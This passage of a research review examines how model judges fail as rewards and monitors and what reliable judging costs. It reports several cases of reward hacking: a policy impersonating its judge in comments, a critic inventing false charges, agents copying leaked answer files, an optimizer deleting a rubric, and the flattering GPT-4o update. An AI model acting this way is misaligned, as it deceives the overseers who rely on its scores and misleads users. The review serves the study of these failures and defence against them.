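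The two studies are compatible if comparing answers directly makes a judge more sensitive to every kind of difference. That sensitivity helps when one answer is better in substance but hurts when the answers differ mainly in style. A policy's answers to the same prompt often become more alike in substance during training, so style may decide a growing share of comparisons. Neither study tested this, and the judges used by Tripathi and colleagues, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, are much less capable than current ones.

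### An opponent who argues back

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) provides direct evidence from training. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the true answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

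The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it graded one at a time, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. One likely reason is that correctness can't determine the winner when both solutions are correct or both are incorrect. The policy initially solved about 65% of the problems, so this would happen in 54% of pairs if its solutions were independently right or wrong. The real share is probably higher, since both solutions in a pair are for the same problem. A judge grading one solution can also reject it, but a judge comparing two wrong solutions has to pick one. This may explain why comparison did worse here than on open-ended chat, where answers differ by degrees.

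Debate worked better. In each round, the policy writes a solution, and a second copy of the policy writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and decides whether the solution's final answer is correct. The researchers repeat this judgment eight times and reward the solution with the share of favorable verdicts, r, and the critic with 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favor the solution, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Both roles train the same model, so the critic improves along with the solver and doesn't become outdated as a fixed baseline does.

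| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Exact answer check | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the exact check. Its larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak for much longer, which matters most on tasks where a developer can't measure accuracy and doesn't know when to stop training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak as the reward rose, and the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

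The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Critics still objected to ambiguities in the problem's wording. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward depended only on winning.

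The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and false charges, and the judge often believed them. Adding a rebuttal by the solver brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with an ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues tested only math, where a critic can point to a specific wrong step. It is unclear how well a critique would work for an essay, where the judge may have no firm way to tell a fair objection from a persuasive one.

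### Changing one feature and keeping the content

Counterfactuals can also test the judge itself. A researcher changes one feature of an answer, such as its length or style, keeps the content the same, and checks whether the score changes. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) did this in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, starting with about 50,000 pairs in which people or other labelers had preferred the longer answer. They used GPT-4o-mini to write shorter and longer versions of the answers, for instance by removing repetition or inserting filler, and a classifier to check that the meaning had not changed.

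A pair counted as biased if more than half of these edits reversed a reward model's preference, and 47% of the pairs met this definition. The figure doesn't apply to pairs in general, because the study selected cases in which length and preference already went together. The clearest evidence of bias is a score that rises when someone adds filler. A drop isn't a sign of bias, because padding can make an answer worse.

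Kim, Oh and Lee then retrained a reward model on the edited pairs. On comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. It had stopped favoring length but was no better than chance at picking the better short answer. Even so, the policy trained with it gave answers that were 45% shorter on average than those of a policy trained with the original reward model, and its win rate against Llama-2-7B on AlpacaEval rose from 28% to 33%, or from 19% to 37% after adjusting for length.

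Edits of this kind could also help with panels, whose scores alone can't reveal a shared error. The developer knows, independently of the panel, that the two versions deserve the same score or that the padded one deserves less. If every judge scores the padded version higher, the panel has a shared bias toward length, and the developer can discover this without human grades. The method works only for features that someone thinks to edit.

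### Errors about the difference itself

A comparison cancels the errors a judge makes equally about both texts, but not its errors about what distinguishes them. Suppose a new answer cites an invented study and the baseline cites nothing. If the judge takes the study to be real, it will overrate the new answer in a direct comparison just as it would in a separate grade. Training then makes the difference larger, because it rewards the policy for whatever makes its answers look better than the baseline.

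One approach is to make the judge state which differences it is relying on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained judges to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. A factual mistake is material, while length or formatting usually isn't. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria and applies each criterion to both answers before picking a winner.

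In training, the judge was rewarded only for correct verdicts, and the reward was larger the more closely the differences and criteria it gave matched a reference list. A correct verdict reached on the wrong grounds therefore received little reward. A larger language model wrote the reference lists, and the researchers kept only those that led to the labeled preference. If that model was wrong about which differences matter, the judge could learn the same mistake.

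The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 81.1% on two benchmarks of pairwise judging, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o. Its lead was larger on the chat portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge favors style over content. It scored 73.1% there, compared with 67.2% for GPT-4o, but was still wrong on more than a quarter of the comparisons despite being trained to look for the right differences.

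## Reports from working systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers could detect a judge's failures by comparing its scores with a gold score. Companies that use judges in their products often have no gold score, and tend to discover failures when a result looks suspiciously good or users complain.

### Prompts rewritten to raise a judge's score

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automated loops that improve prompts. In the main loop, an agent reviews contracts, and an automatic evaluation that includes a model judge grades its work. A second language model, the optimizer, rewrites the agent's prompt, and the loop keeps the new version if the pass rate doesn't fall. The optimizer searches for whatever scores well, even though no model's weights change. A similar loop rewrites a judge's prompt to bring its code-quality scores closer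 to a set of reference scores.

Wahi describes twelve kinds of failure in four classes, although the paper gives the total as eleven.

| Class | Kinds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | 4 | The judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded errors, and praised it as defensive |
| Faulty scoring software or metrics | 3 | The software replaced unreadable verdicts with a default score |
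| Wrong reference labels | 2 | An import error marked contract violations as acceptable |
| Reward hacking | 3 | The agent copied the reference answers |

A panel could help with at most five of the twelve problems, namely the four biases and one form of reward hacking that exploited the judge's preference for certain wording. The other seven would affect a panel of any size. For example, when the import error mislabeled a contract with missing tax clauses, the agent lost credit for correctly reporting the omission, and the optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A panel using the same label would have made the same mistake.

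In one failure, the optimizer replaced the code-quality judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned free-form text without scores, and the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the broken prompt. A constant score can have a lower average error than a judge that is too lenient. Suppose four repositories deserve 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.75 points, while a constant 3 has an average error of 1 point. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the failure, but the paper's log of automatic rejections also includes it.

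In another failure, agents found and copied reference answers that earlier runs had left in their working folders. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. One case mistakenly required the agent to report a single period as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so the perfect score revealed the cheating. Wahi now includes such impossible cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a warning sign.

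The logs show the copying, including one agent's stated plan to output the expected text. How much the copying inflated the score is less certain, because some agents without tools timed out trying to open files they were instructed to read. Removing the tools may therefore also have made the task harder to do without copying.

The optimizer also exploited one judge's bias toward certain words. It made the agent begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of them, and the judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at identifying violations. The controlled experiments produced the same kind of exploitation, but in this case nobody had planted the flaw.

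### Fixed checks around the judge

Wahi's remedy is to let ordinary code overrule the language models. Each proposed edit to a prompt has to pass three stages:

1. Code rejects the edit if it makes too many changes, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the prompt's output format.
2. A language model reviews whether the edit states a general rule or merely memorizes test cases. Its approval can't override a rejection by the code.
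3. The software applies the edit, reruns the test cases, and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

In about fifty rounds across ten sets of cases, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved an edit that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others were closer to false alarms, because the optimizer's instructions allowed up to three new examples per round but the code allowed only one.

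Wahi counts each of the 13 as a bad change prevented, but ran no comparison without the checks. The third stage also depends on the judge wherever the judge determines the pass rate. The preamble of favored words would have raised the pass rate and survived, and new cases graded by the same judge would not have exposed it. So the checks are better at stopping broken prompts and leaked answers than at correcting a judge's bias.

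Four rewrites of the code-quality rubric failed to raise the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%. Having the judge give its reasons before the score, without changing the rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. That gain was only three more matches among the 54 repositories, in a single run, and a language model had supplied 39 of the reference scores.

### The GPT-4o rollback

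In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI first attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

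OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had limited flattery, but it doesn't say what that signal was.

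To see how this could happen, suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. Three changes that each add 0.12 to w would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would raise w above that threshold.

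A panel of judges that averages its scores has the same weakness as OpenAI's signals, although those signals weren't a panel because they measured different things. Each added judge reduces the weight of the others, including any judge that recognizes the exploit. Taking the lowest score would still favor the flattering answer in this example, because its lowest score is 0.6 and the honest answer's is 0.5. That rule also works only if the scores are on comparable scales.

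OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had begun to reward. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on them, just as a policy that fools its training judge can also fool a similar gold judge.

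Interconnects, an AI newsletter, estimates that OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before releasing the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Flattery wasn't explicitly on the list of things to test. OpenAI released the update because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

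OpenAI observed the flattery, the good test results and the testers' unease. But its account of the role of user feedback is an "early assessment", and it reports no training run without that signal for comparison.

### A reward that favored goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Answers written with an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other answers.

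OpenAI compared training answers that mentioned creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Although this reward applied only when the personality was switched on, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI suggests that later training spread the habit by reusing model-written answers as examples.

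The comparison shows that the reward favored answers with these words, but those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. The explanation of how the habit spread is inferred from rates that rose together. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

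OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model, a rubric or something else produced the personality reward. The case resembles the experiment in which Wang, Hao and colleagues added a reward bonus for particular words, except that OpenAI didn't know its reward contained one. A panel might have diluted the bonus if the other judges didn't give higher scores for mentioning goblins, though any judge asked to reward playful writing could have had the same bias.

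### Judges that change during training

One way to respond when a policy learns to exploit a fixed judge is to keep updating the judge during training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes such a method for its 2025 model Kimi K2. On tasks without an exact check, such as writing a research report, the model grades its own answers against rubrics. Training keeps updating the model as a grader, using its current answers to tasks that do have an exact check.

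This should help to the extent that judging skill carries over from math and code to essays. The account includes no measurement of that transfer and no comparison with a model trained using a fixed critic. Self-grading is also risky because the critic and the writer are the same model and may share errors. In experiments by Rentschler and Roberts, a policy that judged itself eventually learned to exploit its own verdicts, but true answers to a small share of questions largely prevented this. Kimi's exact checks might have a similar effect, though they update the critic and don't directly correct its verdicts on essays.

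DeepSeek was more cautious with its R1 model. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) says that DeepSeek did not use language models to evaluate answers in any of R1's training after pretraining, and notes that DeepSeek's technical report gave reward hacking as the reason. The first claim is too broad, since DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks but used them for general requests.

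Another approach is to update the rubric during training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes how the training method for DR Tulu, a model that writes research reports, added a negative rule against each new form of reward hacking the developers detected. The survey also describes StitchCUDA, which combines rubric scores with a reward for code that runs, so that superficially satisfying the rubric earns no reward.

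New rules can cover only the exploits that a person or program has detected. Developers also have to add them quickly, because in experiments by Lyu and colleagues a new exploit soon replaced a blocked one. Developers don't have to anticipate particular tricks to test whether the code runs, but they have no equivalent test for essays.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published a method for auditing judges. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that the method has three parts.

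The first test is to run a judge several times on the same output, since large swings in its score suggest an ambiguous rubric. Consistent scores don't show that the judge is right. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that judges can give stable verdicts while their reasoning changes, and recommends using code to check rules wherever possible. Google's *Build an expert judge*, published on Chrome for Developers, advises setting the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. At that setting, a judge will mostly repeat its mistakes as consistently as its correct verdicts.

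The second part is to compare the judge with human experts and correct for chance agreement. If 90% of the test outputs are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time but has a Cohen's kappa of 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that chance-corrected agreement on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

The third part is to use several judges. One version gives each criterion to a separate judge, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to separate the criteria. Judges often found that an answer broke a rule when they checked that rule alone, but found no violation when they checked the same rule as part of a longer list, and this inconsistency grew with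 the length of the list. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed its verdict in this way on an answer that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old.

Google also recommends running at least two different models on each output and using their consensus to detect problems without immediate human review. Disagreement is a useful sign of a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that the judges are right, since even Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimously wrong. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Both methods still require some human labels.

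### Judges as monitors and gates

The education company MagicSchool uses panels to find bad outputs after its product has written them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the judges' warnings were correct at first. MagicSchool then required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a warning, chose a suitable model for each of its 21 evaluators, and softened the rubrics. False alarms fell by 99%, and the share of correct warnings rose to 49%.

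If both periods had similar traffic, 1,000 warnings before the change would have contained about 6 real failures and 994 false alarms. Afterward, there would have been about 10 false alarms and roughly as many real failures. The evaluators also caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures, but this is little evidence that they catch subtler ones. Because MagicSchool made three changes, these totals don't show how much the repeated runs contributed.

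This panel issues a warning only when every run of the judge rejects an output. That suits monitoring because it limits false alarms, which waste reviewers' time. The panel would make a poor reward for training, since a policy could avoid a warning by fooling the judge in a single run.

FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of a post on Netflix's technology blog, describes a model that writes one-sentence reasons for recommending a film or show. A judge accepts or rejects each sentence before customers see it, and the model uses the judge's criticism to revise. Revising a sentence until the judge accepts it is a mild form of optimization against the judge.

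At Netflix, people regrade about 300 sentences a week. If their grades and the judge's diverge, Netflix recalibrates the judge, and a person must approve any change to the rubric. During a trial, the system wrote hundreds of thousands of sentences a week. If one in a thousand accepted sentences were misleading, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them in about 74% of weeks, while hundreds could reach viewers. The sample is better at detecting a broad decline in the judge than a rare exploit. Netflix reports statistically significant differences in its tests but doesn't give their size.

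### What company reports can establish

Companies decide which failures and successes to publish, so these cases can't show how common judge failures are. Wahi warns against inferring how often each kind of failure occurs, even within the systems that produced the failures. OpenAI had to explain the GPT-4o update because users had seen the result, but a company can keep quiet about a bad training run if it never releases the model.

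Few of the accounts include a control. A company that finds a harmful reward has good reason to remove it and fix several other things immediately, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. None of these companies reports training the same model once with a single judge and once with a panel.

These reports cover only failures that someone noticed. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins because "goblin" is a rare and distinctive word. If a reward had instead made its models slightly too confident, OpenAI would have had no single word to search for, and users might have liked the answers better.

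## Measurements of cost: what reliable judging takes in money and human labels

Developers could catch more failures by running more judges and paying people to check more outputs, but both cost money. Although each judge verdict is cheap, training needs a great many of them. Human labels are expensive, and judges replace fewer of them than one might expect.

### Counting the calls

Suppose a training run lasts 300 steps and the policy writes 256 outputs per step. Pointwise judging then takes 76,800 calls for one judge and 230,400 for a panel of three. Pairwise judging takes more. If the outputs come in groups of eight, each step has 32 groups with 28 pairs each. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 1,792 calls per judge per step, or 537,600 over the whole run. Comparing each output only with a fixed baseline, in both orders, takes 153,600 calls per judge over the run.

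*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) gives OpenAI's list prices for April 2026. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Grading one short answer with a brief explanation cost about a third of a cent. At that price, one judge's 76,800 verdicts for the run cost about $255, and three judges cost about $770. The pairwise comparisons within groups would cost at least $1,800, because each call must also include a second answer. Prices were much higher in 2023, when *JudgeLM* put the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgments at about $4,000. At that rate, the same 76,800 verdicts would cost about $3,100.

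These totals are low partly because the judge writes little. If it wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the output alone would cost 6 cents per verdict, and one judge would cost about $4,600 for the run.

### Asking the same judge eight times

Lail tested ways to improve a judge without training it, using about 1,750 examples from RewardBench 2. Each example has one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and it succeeds only if the correct answer gets the highest grade with no tie. Lail tried averaging eight grades from the same model and adding to the prompt one sentence about what matters for the type of task. For math, Lail told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and the final answer.

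The last column of the table applies the measured costs to the run of 76,800 outputs.

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one grade | 71.7% | $260 |
| GPT-5.4, one grade, added criterion | 74.7% | $270 |
| GPT-5.4, eight grades | 81.5% | $1,270 |
| GPT-5.4, eight grades, added criterion | 83.6% | $1,340 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight grades | 79.2% | $290 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight grades, added criterion | 81.5% | $310 |
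| GPT-5.4 nano, eight grades | 71.4% | $120 |

The added criterion raised accuracy by 3.0 points at almost no cost, though a developer has to know the type of task to write it. Averaging eight grades added 9.8 points and cost only five times as much as a single grade, because OpenAI charges for the input once when a developer requests several replies in one call. Three grades gave about two thirds of the gain. The best value came from the mini model with eight grades and the criterion, which matched eight grades from the full model at about a quarter of the cost.

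Much of the gain came from breaking ties. Going from one grade per answer to eight cut the number of tied examples, which Lail counts as failures, from 353 to 77. It also raised the share of examples in which a wrong answer won outright from about 8% to 14%. If most of the original ties were between the correct answer and one other, breaking them by coin flip would have done almost as well as the extra grades. A finer scale is still useful in training, where equal grades give the policy nothing to learn from.

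Averaging repeated grades from the same judge reduces only the random part of its error. Suppose a judge's grades average 7.3 for a padded answer and 7.0 for a better, shorter one, and single grades vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. If the grades are normally distributed, the padded answer scores higher 58% of the time with one grade per answer, 73% with eight, and 98% with a hundred.

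Lail's data show the same limit. The mini model picked the same winner as the full model in 65% of examples with one grade and 79% with eight. Lail attributes the remaining disagreement, on about a fifth of the examples, to systematic differences that no number of mini grades would resolve. Some judges also have little randomness to remove. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts when asked again at a temperature of 1.

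### Paying for a strong judge only in doubtful cases

A strong judge costs less if it scores only the outputs that a cheap judge is likely to get wrong. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a reward model that compares two answers. Reward models are fast, but they can do badly on unfamiliar text. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a leading reward model was right only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was right 78.9% of the time.

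The reward model also estimates how unfamiliar each pair of answers is, based on its distance from the training data, and sends pairs above a set threshold to the strong judge. The method doesn't escalate a pair merely because its two answers are close in quality, since people disagree about such pairs too and a stronger judge would help little. For the same number of calls to the strong judge, sending unfamiliar pairs improved accuracy more than sending random ones and led to better policies.

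Comparing every pair once in the example run takes 268,800 comparisons, which would cost about $16,000 with a strong judge at 6 cents each. Using the strong judge for only a tenth of them would reduce its cost to about $1,600.

However, the strong judge never receives the errors that the reward model learned from its training data. If the people who labeled that data preferred long answers, the reward model will confidently score padded answers higher and treat them as familiar. The method should work better against the strange outputs of extremal Goodhart, provided the strong judge doesn't misjudge them too.

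Other warning signs work less well. Lail used the spread of the mini model's eight grades to decide how often to call the full model. With an average of at most two full-model calls per answer, this method reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while the mini model alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. The spread correlated only weakly with mistakes (0.13). A judge with a fixed bias gives similar wrong grades, so a rule based on spread would never send them to the full model.

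### Leaving the hardest cases to people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human labels to decide when to trust a judge. They measure the judge's confidence by prompting it five times, each time with five examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the resulting probabilities. Using 500 human-labeled pairs, they then start with a very strict confidence threshold and lower it for as long as they can be 90% sure that the judge still agrees with people as often as required.

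Each pair goes first to a cheap judge, Mistral-7B, then, if necessary, to GPT-3.5 and finally to GPT-4. The first judge whose confidence reaches its threshold decides. If none does, the method gives no verdict and a person has to decide.

With a target of 90% agreement on Reddit summaries, the three judges decided 55.7% of the pairs, and GPT-4 made fewer than half of those decisions. The method met its target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it gave its choice a probability of at least 90% met the target in only 42% of splits, because judges tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them. With a target of 80% on Chatbot Arena, the method decided 79.1% of the pairs, and the two cheaper judges decided 88.1% of those.

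The remaining cases can still be expensive. For a million pairs of summaries, people would have to decide about 443,000.

The method also never escalates a pair on which the judge is confidently wrong under all five prompts. The prompts imitate five people, but one model produces all the answers, so all five share its weaknesses. A 90% target allows one decision in ten to be wrong, and those errors may all be of one kind. The guarantee applies only to pairs like the 500 used to set the threshold, and a policy in training soon produces different ones. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* adds that higher confidence doesn't always mean less disagreement with people, and trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

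### One small judge trained to imitate a panel

A developer can also pay for a panel once and train a small model on its discussions. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several large models judge pairs of chatbot answers and discuss their disagreements. A final judge decided when the models couldn't agree. The researchers then trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters to write every speaker's part in such a discussion itself.

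The small judge scored 91.3% on RewardBench, compared with 94.5% for the full panel, which had 260 billion parameters in total. The small judge took 1.5 minutes for 100 verdicts and the panel took 2.9, so the example run would spend about 19 hours on judging instead of 37. Training on discussions gave 83.8% accuracy on RM-Bench before any reinforcement learning, compared with 78.6% for training on the panel members' separate verdicts.

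The researchers started with 20,000 pairs that people had labeled, and kept about 8,500 on which the panel's verdict matched the label. Dropping the pairs the panel got wrong keeps its known mistakes out of the training data, but it also means the small judge isn't trained to correct the panel's shared errors. The small judge also has no other model to refer cases to, and when all the speakers in its discussion agree on a wrong verdict, nothing in the discussion indicates a problem.

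Further training on 200 to 500 labeled examples from related data raised the small judge's RewardBench score to 93.3%, closing more than half of its gap to the panel.

### Checking many rules in one call

The cheapest way to apply a long rubric is to check all of it in one call, but this can change the verdicts. Liao and colleagues gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior. They compared each judge's verdict from a single call with the verdict from checking each rule in its own call and counting any broken rule as a violation. Depending on the judge, the two verdicts differed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

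Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the individual rules also shifted significantly, almost always toward leniency. In one example, an AI told a slightly drunk person to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B marked the answer as a violation when it checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behavior, but judged that the answer encouraged safe behavior when it checked all 57 rules together.

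The increase with list length comes partly from how Liao and colleagues count. If each separate check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations, even if the judge were no more lenient with the full list. The study also has no correct verdicts for comparison, so it doesn't show that separate checks are more accurate. The shifts on individual rules are better evidence of leniency because they don't depend on adding up false alarms.

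Making judges write a verdict on each rule before their overall verdict reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two. Training worked better. When Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts, its inconsistency fell from 71% to 38%. They also had a model rewrite the rules to add explicit priorities and exceptions. After the rewrite, about a fifth of the conversations became consistent and 4% became inconsistent.

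Separate calls avoid the problem but are expensive. With 57 calls per output, the example run would need 4.4 million verdicts from each judge, at a cost of about $14,600. A single call is cheaper, but it makes the judge more lenient, and the extra bad outputs it accepts may give a policy more errors to exploit. Liao and colleagues didn't test this in training.

### Why judges save so few human labels

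Developers still need outside labels, because a panel's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its judges share. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how much developers can save by collecting a few labels and having a judge supply the rest.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model's answers are correct. A judge grades a very large number of answers, and people grade a random sample of n. The simplest corrected estimate is

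judge's average grade + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the n labeled answers

The correction removes the judge's bias, but it is noisy because it comes from only n answers. With the best weighting of the two sources, the n labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with random samples and yes-or-no grades. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. The labels are then worth at most twice their number, however many verdicts the judge gives.

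Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. The table shows three judges whose verdicts on its answers are also right 90% of the time.

| Judge | What 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 1,000 |
| Rejects half of the wrong answers and 5.6% of the correct ones | about 1,250 |
| Rejects all of the wrong answers and 11% of the correct ones | 1,800 |

The last judge never accepts a wrong answer, but half of the answers it rejects are correct. People still have to check a sample of its rejections to estimate how many are mistakes.

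In tests on the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model being judged could save up to a factor of four, so judges are more useful where checking an answer is much easier than writing it. The limit applies to any source of verdicts, including poorly instructed human workers and panels of models. A panel can exceed it only if its combined verdict is right more often than the model being judged.

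Skipping the correction is cheaper but can lead to wrong rankings. A judge that scores 95% of answers correctly can overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 10 points. Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain can also bias a comparison if it abstains more often for some models than for others.

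Correcting for a suspected bias without labels can also make results worse. In one test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the method found fewer of the two best answers after a correction for length (52%, down from 58%), because longer answers did rank higher in the reference rankings.

### The price of a guarantee

Guaranteeing how far a panel can overrate the winner of a best-of-n search takes far more labels. The guarantee that Afrin and Shihab offer for scores with a fixed range requires an upper limit on the variance of the panel's error, which they estimate from pairs of answers to the same prompt. The panel and two outside measures of quality score both answers. With m pairs, the upper limit is the measured variance plus

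C₁C₂√(log(1/δ) / (2m))

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the range of the scores and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong.

Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers to math problems, with C₁ = C₂ = 2 and δ = 0.025. The added term was 0.61, while the typical measured variance was only 0.017. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates that they tested, the guarantee allowed the largest error the scores permit, so it ruled out nothing. They estimate that shrinking the added term to the size of the measured variance would take about 100,000 pairs. An exact check can supply one of the outside measures for math, but not for essays. If an expert charges $5 per essay, grading 100,000 pairs of essays once would cost $1 million.

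Even 100,000 pairs would not be enough to make this version of the guarantee useful. The guarantee includes an allowance for rare large errors, (c/3) × log(K/δ), where c is the largest possible error and K is the number of candidates. With c = 2 and K = 32, the allowance is 4.8, more than twice the largest possible error, and extra pairs don't reduce it. The 100,000 pairs would give a precise estimate of the variance, but a useful guarantee would also need stronger assumptions about rare errors.

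### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to estimate a system's average quality from 10,000 outputs. An expert grade costs $5, and a model judge that reasons at length costs 6 cents per verdict, or $600 for all the outputs. Suppose also that each judge's error has the same variance as quality, and that the correlation between judges' errors is either 0.39, which Kohli measured, or zero.

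Averaging the scores of J judges gives an error variance of v = 0.39 + 0.61/J in the correlated case and v = 1/J in the independent case. The squared correlation between the panel's score and quality is then ρ² = 1/(1 + v). After paying for the judges, the developer spends the remaining money on n labels. By the formula for the corrected estimate, these labels give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/10,000)) labels would without a judge.

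| Judges | Labels the developer can buy | Value in labels, correlation 0.39 | Value in labels, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,880 | 3,170 | 3,170 |
| 3 | 1,640 | 3,450 | 4,400 |
| 9 | 920 | 2,440 | 5,030 |

The first judge is well worth its price. When the judges' errors are correlated, two more judges add only 9%, and a panel of nine is worth less than a single judge because it uses more than half of the money for labels. Nine judges with independent errors would be worth buying. Nine correlated judges would also be worth buying if they were equally accurate but cost a third of a cent per verdict, because the panel would then cost only $300 and be worth about 4,300 labels.

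In training, the developer also needs human labels to detect exploits that the whole panel accepts. For the run of 76,800 outputs, three judges at a third of a cent per verdict cost $770. The rest of a $10,000 budget pays for about 1,850 expert grades, enough to check 300 accepted outputs every 50 steps. If 1% of accepted outputs contain an exploit, each check has a 95% chance of including at least one.

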